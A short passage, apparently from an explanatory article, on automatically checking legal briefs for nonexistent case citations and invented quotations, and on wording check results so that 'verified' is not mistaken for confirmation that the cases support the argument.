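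Automatic look-up is easiest for things with a standard reference, such as court decisions. A look-up before filing would have flagged *Booth v. Allstate*, and a search for exact words would have flagged the invented quotations in *AFGE v. Trump*. That search would also have flagged some genuine quotations in which a lawyer had changed a capital letter or left out a phrase, so somebody would have to check the warnings. A clean result also needs careful wording, because a partner who reads "27 citations verified" may think that all 27 support the brief. "All 27 decisions exist; no one has confirmed that they support the argument" would make clear that someone still has to read them.
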